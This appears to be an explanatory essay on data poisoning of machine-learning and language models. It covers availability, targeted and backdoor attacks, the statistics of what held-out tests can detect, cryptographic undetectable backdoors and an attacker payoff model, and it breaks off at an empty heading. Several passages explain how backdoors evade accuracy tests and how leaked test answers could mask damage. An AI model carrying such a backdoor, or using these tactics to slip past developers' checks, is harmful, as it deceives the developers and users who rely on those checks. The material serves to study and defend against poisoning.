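# Why accuracy loss exposes data poisoning, and why attackers of large models are expected to prefer targeted attacks

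## What data poisoning is, and the argument that attackers avoid lowering accuracy

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. An attacker can do this without access to the finished model, by planting material where the developer will collect it for training. Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, while others want it to work normally except in a few cases they choose.

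According to a common argument, attackers have little reason to degrade a large model's overall performance. Doing so takes a great deal of poisoned data, and the developer will see the damage in testing and can discard the training run. On this view, a careful attacker would leave accuracy alone and make a narrow, hidden change, so defenders should look for narrow changes first. The argument combines several claims about how much poisoned data an attack needs, what tests detect, and what attackers want, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

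### How developers train a large model, and where outsiders can reach the data

A language model predicts text. It consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the open internet. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad language ability that is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it on smaller, more selective sets of examples and rewarding it for good answers. Fine-tuning often continues after release.

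Few developers publish what goes into a model, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's team made a model with 32 billion weights. The team pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, GitHub code and Wikipedia, among other sources. A further stage, which the team calls midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of better material. The team's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after the team removed duplicates, spam, private information and low-quality text.

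An outsider can reach such data without breaking into anything. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who uploads harmful material to the internet and waits for someone to scrape it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that attackers can also use open datasets and outside data vendors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Fine-tuning data is exposed too, since it often comes from public instruction sets, crowd workers and users' own conversations (*Pick Your Poison*, 2026).

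Filtering can help an attacker whose pages get past it. The Olmo team repeated its best web pages up to seven times in the training mix, so the model could train several times on a poisoned page that passed for excellent writing.

According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most research on outside attackers assumes a poison rate (the poisoned share of the training data) of 5% or less, because a larger share might alert the model's builder. A malicious builder has no such limit and could poison the entire dataset.

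### What developers measure

To find out whether a model has learned anything general, developers run a held-out test, a measurement on data that they kept out of training. For tasks with right answers the usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. For plain text it is often perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives the i-th token of a passage of N tokens the probability pᵢ, then

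perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gave a probability of one in twenty to each token that actually came next would have a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better. The Olmo team used a related measure, bits per byte, which scores the same kind of prediction error per byte of text, so that the way a model splits text into tokens affects the score less.

Developers also test data before they commit to it. For midtraining, the Olmo team mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text and trained an existing model a little further on the mixture. It then compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The team was looking for data that helps, but the comparison would also expose a dataset that did broad damage. It would not reveal poison scattered through the web text, because both models would have trained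 on it.

### Poisoning a spam filter

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the different kinds of poisoning with a small system, a spam filter that scores messages by their words and retrains regularly on incoming mail.

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse on inputs in general. To attack a spam filter this way, the attacker sends spam full of words common in ordinary email. The filter retrains on it, learns to associate those words with spam, and starts blocking legitimate mail. The owner soon notices that messages are missing.

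Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs or topics. For example, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words appear can't tell the two apart, so the harmless version teaches it to let the pitch through. The same method can also make the filter block a particular message, such as a rival's offer.

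A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The spammer might send months of innocent messages that all carry the same invented order code. Once the filter treats the code as a sign of honest mail, the spammer can get spam through by including it. Nobody else uses the code, so the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail, called its clean accuracy, hardly changes. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

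A fourth kind of attack, behavioural poisoning, shifts a model's preferences, claims or advice without needing a trigger. It doesn't apply to a filter that only sorts mail, but it becomes possible if a language model replaces the filter and also summarises messages and answers questions about them. The attacker could train the model to describe one bank slightly too favourably whenever banks come up.

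### How the argument took shape

The vocabulary comes from the same Berkeley group. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses intrusion detectors, which are programs that sort network traffic into normal and hostile. It separates integrity attacks, which let hostile traffic pass as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false alarms and missed attacks that the detector becomes useless. It separately ranks attacks from targeted to indiscriminate by how many inputs the attacker cares about. In their 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues stressed that the two distinctions are independent. For example, they classify blocking a single message as a targeted availability attack.

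Later writers merged the distinction between availability and integrity attacks with the one between indiscriminate and targeted attacks. NIST uses "availability" for indiscriminate degradation and classifies targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity attacks. This matters because the argument about visibility depends on how many inputs an attack affects, while the original distinction between availability and integrity was about the type of error.

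Early work treated broad damage as a feasible attack. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues had proposed a special test set for catching poisoning, but it was made up of known intrusions, their variants and similar-looking points, so it was aimed at attackers who wanted some intrusion to go undetected.

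Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wrote in their review *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that the testing phase can reveal an attack on availability because the attack lowers the model's accuracy, while a backdoor leaves overall accuracy unchanged and is very hard to detect. The point about availability attacks is closer to a definition than a finding, because an attack that raises a model's error on new data also raises the error measured by a test on new data, provided the damage is large enough and the test covers it.

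Souri and colleagues wrote that targeted and backdoor attacks generally require altering a smaller share of the data than availability attacks do, and are harder to detect on held-out data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) repeated the contrast and called for security tests beyond ordinary accuracy. The German review took most of its examples from computer vision, Souri's group worked on image classifiers, and Khan and Abusager used small classical models on pictures of digits and clothes, so applying the conclusion to large language models requires further evidence.

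### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a recommendation.

1. **Lowering a large model's general quality takes a lot of poison.** Controlled experiments bear on this most directly, by training models on steadily more poisoned data. Souri and colleagues report that newer availability attacks do degrade modern deep networks but often require changes to a large proportion of the data. The SpamBayes result shows that this is no general law of learning. It also matters where the poison goes in: 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 55 billion tokens, and 1% of its midtraining data is 1 billion.

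2. **The loss shows on held-out tests.** Theory can establish how small a loss a given test can pick up, and developers' records show whether they noticed real ones. NIST calls availability attacks "usually detectable" by standard metrics. But a score is only low compared with what the developer expected, and the developer of a new model has no clean twin to set beside it. Readings taken in the middle of a run are harder still. Ettinger and colleagues explain that a half-trained model's scores depend heavily on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. For their 32-billion-weight model they averaged four saved copies, taken 1,000 steps apart, to monitor performance.

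3. **The developer can discard the run cheaply enough.** Budgets and training logs are the evidence here. Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that price the first phase of pretraining comes to roughly $1.95 million and midtraining to about $74,000, so a bad midtraining set is a nuisance and a bad pretraining set is a serious loss. For a leading system, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, the stakes are far higher. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, saves part of the cost. It does not remove the poison, and unless the developer finds the bad data the next run will go the same way.

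4. **Narrow attacks cost less and do not show.** These are two claims, and experiments have to measure both the amount of poison and the clean accuracy. Narrow does not always mean cheap. Souri's group notes that an earlier method needed several hundred altered pictures to make a model reliably misclassify one chosen picture, and that a hidden-trigger attack with 25 altered pictures worked just over 10% of the time. The choice of examples matters as well as their number: in *Pick Your Poison*, different sets of the same size gave attack success rates anywhere from 3% to 80%.

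5. **Attackers want what narrow attacks give.** No laboratory experiment can show this. It takes a record of what real attackers have done, and some idea of who they are. The examples in the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues are a virus author who wants viruses to get through and a merchant who wants a competitor's web traffic blocked, and neither gains much from a system that fails at everything.

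6. **So defenders should put narrow attacks first.** This is a judgement about priorities. Surveys and official guidance can show whether practitioners share it, but not whether it is right. It also assumes that the ordinary tests stay in place. If broad attacks are rare because developers catch them, developers cannot afford to stop looking.

### Where the argument may fail

Some attackers want the damage to be noticed. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues describes an attacker who causes so many errors in an intrusion detector that the administrator switches it off. Similarly, a protester who objects to scraping, or a rival who wants to waste the money of a large model's developer, may count an abandoned training run as a success. For these attackers, the third premise describes the outcome they want.

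Accuracy tests can also miss poisoning. Berghoff and colleagues note an exception to their own rule, in which an attacker lowers accuracy only on images of stop signs. These make up a small fraction of a traffic-sign test, so the overall score would barely change. They add that test results give only heuristic guarantees, since a model can do well by learning accidental patterns in its data. Gradual attacks may also be hard to detect in systems that learn continuously, as the Berkeley group warned in 2006, and developers who keep fine-tuning a model after release face a comparable problem.

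*ToxScreen* (2026) reports backdoored language models that lost almost no performance on clean tasks, though some scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. Whether an attack counts as hidden therefore depends partly on which tests the developer runs. This weakens the argument, which relies on a clear line between visible and hidden poisoning.

The hardest problem is that nobody has counted the hidden attacks. A broad attack that works is easy to notice, while a good backdoor may never be recorded. People cannot read a neural network's weights the way they read a program, so attacks essentially come to light only through the model's incorrect behaviour, according to Berghoff and colleagues. Outside auditors may not have the training data, and developers disclose little about how they train and evaluate their most advanced models. If the public record contains few broad attacks on large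 models, that may be because attackers preferred narrow ones, because hardly anyone tried, or because developers discarded bad runs without learning what spoiled them.

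## Theory: what a held-out test can detect, and how that shapes an attacker's choice

The argument's second premise is that held-out tests reveal a broad loss of quality, and its fourth includes the claim that they do not reveal a narrow change. Simple statistics can make both claims more precise by giving the smallest loss that a developer can distinguish from chance and showing why the score barely changes when an attack affects very few inputs. An attacker who knows these limits can use them to compare broad and targeted attacks.

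### The smallest drop a test can detect

Suppose a developer has two models, one trained on clean data and one on data that may contain poison. The developer tests each on its own random sample of n questions and marks every answer right or wrong. If a model's true accuracy is a, the mark on a single answer has variance a(1 − a), and the average of n independent marks has variance a(1 − a)/n. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the standard error of the difference, which is the typical gap that chance alone produces, is

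SE = √( 2a(1 − a) / n ).

With a = 0.80 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points.

The developer also needs a rule for raising an alarm. Only a drop matters here, so the rule can be one-sided: raise the alarm if the suspect model scores at least 1.645 standard errors lower than the clean one. Two equally good models would set it off 5% of the time. The threshold is then 0.93 points. A model that is truly 0.93 points worse would cross it only half the time, because its own score varies too. To catch a drop 80% of the time, the true drop must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

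smallest detectable drop = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.57 ≈ 1.4 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general version of this formula for language models. He uses a two-sided test, which also detects improvements and raises the figure to about 1.6 points.

The detectable drop is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Many well-known tests have far fewer than 10,000 questions. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models with about 50% accuracy would have to differ by 11 points on HumanEval for this kind of comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level.

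The formula also assumes that questions are independent, and often they are not. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get several wrong together. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Even if they are only 40% too small, a developer who expected to catch a drop of 1.4 points could reliably catch only drops of at least 2.3 points.

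Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an undamaged model fails at least one of them 64% of the time. The developer can divide the 5% among the 20 tests, but this raises the smallest detectable drop on each from 1.4 to about 2.1 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applied a correction for multiple comparisons to a public set of results and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

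### Scoring both models on the same questions

The developer can get more out of a test by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so when two models face the same set, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' marks, the standard error becomes

SE = √( 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ) / n ).

With ρ = 0.5, the paired standard error falls from 0.57 to 0.40 points, and the smallest detectable drop falls from 1.4 to 1.0 points. A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the paired standard error is close to √( a(1 − a)/n ), its value when ρ = 0.5.

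Only questions on which the two models' marks differ can show which is better, so pairing reduces the noise from the rest. If the marks differ on a share q of the n questions, the paired standard error is roughly √(q/n). A lightly fine-tuned model might differ from its parent on only 4% of questions. On a 10,000-question test, the standard error would then be about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer could detect a drop of half a point.

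Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Averaging the scores of several answers per question removes some of that noise. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Variation between training runs

So far the two models have been fixed objects, but training is itself random. The weights start from random values, and the algorithm usually sees the data in random order. Two runs on identical clean data therefore produce models with slightly different true accuracies. If τ is the standard deviation between such runs, a comparison of one clean run with one suspect run has

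SE = √( 2τ² + 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ) / n ).

Adding test questions shrinks only the second term. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest detectable drop is 2.49 × √2 × τ, or about 3.5τ, and only more training runs can lower it.

The table gives the smallest detectable drop in percentage points for models with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5. The last column assumes, for illustration, that τ is half a point.

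| Test questions | Separate samples | Same questions | Same questions, with variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Real values of τ differ widely between experiments. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of how to clean web pages for pretraining, trained a model with 400 million weights five times on the same data. The model's benchmark score averaged 0.154, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. By the 3.5τ rule, comparing a single pair of runs would reliably detect only drops of about 0.014 or more, nearly a tenth of the score. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy between runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data in the same order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation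 between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-question test.

One experiment suggests that an average over many tasks reveals broad damage better than any single task does. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports running the last 10% of a model's training three times, on different data each time. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although accuracy on one task ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. Complete runs would differ more, because these three models shared most of their training.

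Prediction error can vary even less between training runs. The training loss of a language model is the logarithm of its perplexity, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss across five runs of a model with 300 million weights. That corresponds to less than 1% in perplexity, so a rise of about 3% would stand out. But perplexity is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, as *Physics of Language Models* warns, and poison could harm a skill without changing perplexity much.

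Chance can also decide whether damage occurs. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. In two of them the loss rose sharply and did not recover, while the other two stayed stable. An attacker therefore could not rely on such instability, and a developer who saw one run fail could not conclude much about the data from that alone.

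### Working without a clean twin

All these comparisons require a second model trained on clean data, which the developer of a very large model rarely has. Expense limits even experiments at modest scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its experiments with 3-billion-weight models, and its budget allowed only one run for most settings. A developer without a clean second model has to compare the new model with a forecast or with its own earlier checkpoints.

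To make a forecast, the developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve called a scaling law that relates their performance to the amount of computation, and extends the curve to the large model. This works well for pretraining loss, but researchers disagree about how well it works for accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed existing studies and concluded that, more often than not, task performance follows no predictable law. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite for several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. One difficulty is that small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models varying amounts of help and then estimating how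 a large model would do with none.

An uncertain forecast makes the test much blunter. If the forecast has a standard error of σ, the difference between forecast and result has

SE = √( σ² + τ² + a(1 − a)/n ).

Suppose σ is 2 points, τ is half a point and the test has 10,000 questions. The smallest detectable drop is then about 5 points, compared with 1.4 when the developer had a clean twin and ignored variation between runs. Better forecasting would lower that threshold far more than a longer test would.

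Like the Olmo team's dataset comparisons, a forecast can miss poison that is present on both sides of the comparison. If the small models train on the same poisoned collection as the large model and suffer the same harm, the forecast will already be too low, and the large model will match it. Forecasts are best at detecting damage that appears only at full scale, or poisoned data added after the small runs are complete.

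Comparing a model with earlier checkpoints from the same run removes much of the variation between runs, so a sudden fall in accuracy after a new batch of data is good evidence that something went wrong. But poison spread evenly through the data never causes a sudden fall. It makes the model improve more slowly, and without an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, nobody knows how fast it should have improved.

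Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring this variation over the last few checkpoints, because repeating a large run with different seeds costs too much. This misses the variation that comes from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. Wang shows that careful analysis can reveal differences hidden by noise. He used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Unpaired statistics showed no meaningful difference between them. Pairing the questions gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

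### Changes too rare to show

For narrow attacks the problem is of another kind, and better statistics can do little about it. Take a clean model and a poisoned one that give different answers only on some set of inputs, S. Let p be the probability that a test question falls in S. Outside S the two models give the same answers and earn the same marks, so those questions contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. Inside S, the marks on a question can differ by at most 1. Averaging over all questions gives

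| accuracy of clean model − accuracy of poisoned model | ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The difference reaches p only if the clean model gets everything in S right and the poisoned model gets everything in S wrong.

Suppose the trigger is so unusual that one test question in a million contains it. The attack can then lower accuracy by at most 0.0001 points. On a test of 10,000 questions, the chance that even one falls in S is

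1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The developer would need about 3/p questions, or three million, for a 95% chance of including one such question, and would still have to notice it. On a test of 10,000 questions, one extra wrong answer changes the score by 0.01 percentage points, while the standard error is 0.57 points.

The set doesn't have to be so rare. If S covers 1% of the test, it contains about 100 of the 10,000 questions. Even if the poisoned model got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would drop by at most 1 point, which is less than the 1.4 points that the comparison on separate samples can reliably detect. A developer who scored those 100 questions separately would see accuracy collapse, so whether an attack on a subgroup is detected depends on how finely the developer breaks down the results.

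A similar limit applies to perplexity, although a single badly predicted token can add a lot to the loss. If the attack affects a share p of the test tokens, the average loss changes by at most p times the largest change on any one token. If a model gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion, its loss on any token is at most about 21. If p is one in a million, the average loss then changes by at most about 0.00002, several hundred times less than the variation between runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

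p refers to the test, and the inputs the model receives in use may be very different. An attacker with a backdoor supplies the trigger himself, so an input that almost never appears in a test can appear as often as he likes after release. The developer can change p by writing test questions that contain suspicious phrases or situations. But this requires some idea of what to look for, and the number of possible triggers is enormous.

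### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the models agree everywhere outside S. In practice, poison changes the weights and can also alter answers to ordinary questions. If accuracy outside S changes by at most ε, the total change in accuracy can be as large as p + (1 − p)ε. An accuracy test could therefore catch even an attack with a very rare trigger that also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 3 points.

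Poisoning does not always have side effects. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single added training example can plant a backdoor in some simple models. The attacker picks a random direction in input space and places an example along it with the label they want. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the ordinary data, so the model can learn the attacker's label there and change little elsewhere. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of the same example to any input.

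If the clean data does not vary along the chosen direction and has a mean of zero there, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs as the clean one on clean data. For more general data, Peinemann and colleagues prove that the gap in error between the two models shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set. They did not settle whether a filter would notice the added example. In the worst case their proof requires an extremely large example, though smaller ones worked on the real datasets they tried. Their results show that a narrow attack without side effects is possible in principle, but they cover only linear models and fairly simple neural networks, so large language models have to be tested by experiment.

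The other assumption is that the test set is uncontaminated, and it can fail in two ways. One is that poison gets into the test set. Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing, so if the data contains poison, the test set will too. The poisoned test questions have the attacker's answers marked as correct, so a poisoned model scores higher on them than a clean one, and the attack can raise the measured accuracy. For example, a spammer would benefit if their messages, labelled as honest mail, reached both the training set and the test set of a spam filter.

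Test questions and their answers may also leak into the training data. A model can memorise the answers and score well on those questions even if its general ability has suffered. If both the clean and the poisoned model have memorised a share m of the test, a true drop of Δ appears as (1 − m)Δ, so with 30% of the test memorised, a 2-point drop appears as 1.4 points. The leak hides more of the drop if only the poisoned model has seen the answers. At 80% accuracy, memorising a tenth of the questions cancels a drop of about 2.2 points on the rest. An attacker seeking quiet, general damage could therefore publish answers to popular tests alongside the poison. Testing on new questions that have never been online would defeat this tactic.

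### What cryptographers have proved about hidden backdoors

A developer could try methods other than accuracy tests, such as searching for triggers or studying the weights, but these have theoretical limits too. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible backdoor without assumptions about the attacker, except when there are very few possible inputs. They add that detection can still succeed in specific situations.

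The best-known result is from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

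Goldwasser and her co-authors call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the investigator can see. Black-box access only lets an investigator submit inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access also exposes every weight. The paper also defines a weaker guarantee for investigators who see only average scores, as developers do when they rely on held-out tests. Two models that differ only on a set of inputs with probability p meet this weaker guarantee for accuracy, with an accuracy gap of at most p.

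Their black-box construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The company adds a small circuit to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's output with the one the company wants. Otherwise the output is unchanged. Finding a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible, so the bank cannot find a single input on which the original and modified models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. This is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. But someone who inspects the model's structure might see the added circuit.

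The white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. The first concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a single layer of randomly weighted cosine functions and trains only the final step. The company replaces the ordinary random weights with weights that have a hidden regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle and flips its sign, which flips the model's decision. Telling these weights from ordinary ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. The second construction covers networks with one layer of random ReLU units, a simple and common type of neuron, and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. In both cases, the company can use the correct training data and algorithm and tamper only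 with the random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the range of models to deep networks whose first layer is random and stays frozen during training, with some further restrictions on the other layers. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, and even an investigator with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered model from a clean one. They also point out a weakness in the earlier lattice-based construction, in which, by their measure, someone without the key can find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Separate work from 2024 covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical.

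These results don't prove that web poisoning is undetectable, because in all these constructions the attacker is the trainer, who controls the weights or the random numbers. Someone who plants pages on the internet controls neither, and would have to get the developer's training process to build the hidden mechanism. Web poison also leaves evidence in the training data, whereas in the white-box constructions the investigator can read the training data and finds nothing wrong with it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing methods for finding poison suggest that strategies based on data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable".

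*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026, preprint) offers a more formal reason. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the answers attached to poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a whole class of triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by running the same training process. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it.

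To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights to react to sequences of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. In the easy version, only the number at one secret position mattered. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and models that the defender trained reached 85 to 93%. In the hard version, the rule mixed all 16 numbers in a way related to lattice cryptography. Both the attacker's and the defender's models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

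The defender in these experiments already has examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko proves nothing about detecting a backdoor, and his theorem excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. The cryptographic work therefore does not guarantee either that web poisoning will stay hidden or that a developer will find it.

### What the attacker stands to gain

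The chance of detection is only one part of an attacker's decision. A simple model puts it together with the rest:

expected gain = s[(1 − d)H + dN] − c.

Here s is the chance that the poison gets into the training data and works, and d is the chance that the developer notices it before release. H is what the attacker gains if the poisoned model ships, N is what the attacker gains if the developer notices, and c is the cost of the attack, which the attacker always pays. Security researchers use similar models elsewhere. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020), for example, the attacker always pays the cost and is rewarded only if the attack goes undetected, which amounts to setting N to zero.

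The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| Attack | s | d | H | N | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad damage | 0.5 | 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 20 | −17.5 |
| Narrow attack | 0.3 | 0.10 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Broad damage by a saboteur | 0.5 | 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Narrow attack by a saboteur who gains nothing from hidden changes | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 0.8 |

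In the first two rows, broad damage is more likely to work than the narrow attack and would be worth more if it shipped, but it loses money because the developer nearly always notices it. Its higher cost matters less. If broad damage cost the same as the narrow attack, its expected gain would be 1.5, still well below the narrow attack's 9.8. If the developer noticed it only 10% of the time, the gain would be 25 even at the full cost. With these numbers, broad damage is the better choice once d falls below about 0.4.

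The saboteur prefers broad damage to the narrow attack, although the chance of detecting each is unchanged. If a discarded run is worth 60 to the saboteur, broad damage has an expected payoff of 11. This preference depends on the saboteur having little use for a hidden change. A saboteur who also gained 40 from a hidden backdoor, and 60 if the developer found it, would expect 11.6 from the narrow attack and might choose it instead. In a real case, N depends on how much a discarded run costs the developer and whether the attacker cares about that cost.

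For other attackers, N is negative because the developer might trace the attack and call the police. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) uses this assumption for attacks on computer networks. With N at −30, the narrow attack still yields 8.9, while the yield from broad damage falls to about −32, so punishment mainly deters attacks that the developer is likely to notice.

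An attacker can also do broad damage but keep the drop in accuracy small. With a clean twin, separate samples of 10,000 questions and no variation between runs, the developer would notice a true drop of half a point only about 22% of the time. But a drop that small is probably worth little to the attacker. If H is 5 and s is 0.5, the attack is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 2. Whether anyone could lower a large model's accuracy at that cost depends on how much poison the attack requires.

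The model treats d as fixed, but developers and attackers respond to each other. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) studies a developer who filters out unusual training examples. A loose filter lets extreme poison through, while a strict one also throws away genuine data. The paper proves that no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side could always do better by switching.

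The choice between broad and narrow attacks has the same feature. With the numbers above, a developer would have to catch about 92% of narrow attacks to make them unprofitable, because they cost so little. The developer might therefore shift effort from ordinary accuracy tests to catching narrow attacks. If that lowered the chance of noticing broad damage from 95% to 30%, the expected gain from a broad attack would rise from −17.5 to 15, and an attacker with no interest in sabotage would switch to it.

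## Experiments that try to lower a model's overall quality

The effort a broad attack takes depends mainly on how much poison it needs, and experiments have produced very different results. In one, attack messages that made up 1% of the training mail ruined a spam filter. In another, random tokens that made up 20% of a language model's training data raised its prediction error by only about 1%. The results differ partly because the researchers counted the poison differently, and partly because the experiments used different kinds of models and poison and different dataset sizes.

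### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

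score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ].

The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message, at most 150, into a single score. By default, it labels a message spam if this score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

The dictionary attack is an availability attack in which each spam message contains an entire dictionary. Training on these messages raises the spam scores of ordinary words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and no spam. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its raw score from 0 to about 0.66. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to the attack never weakens the effect on the others, and the best attack includes every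 word the victim might receive.

With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Each attack message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Attack messages built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because they lacked the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

These attack messages were so long that 1% of the messages was far more than 1% of the text. Nelson and colleagues report that when the attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which is about 86% of all tokens. At 1% of the messages, the share would still be about three-quarters. Language model researchers usually measure poison in tokens, and by that measure the dictionary attack needed a lot of poison.

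### A defence that missed the narrow attack

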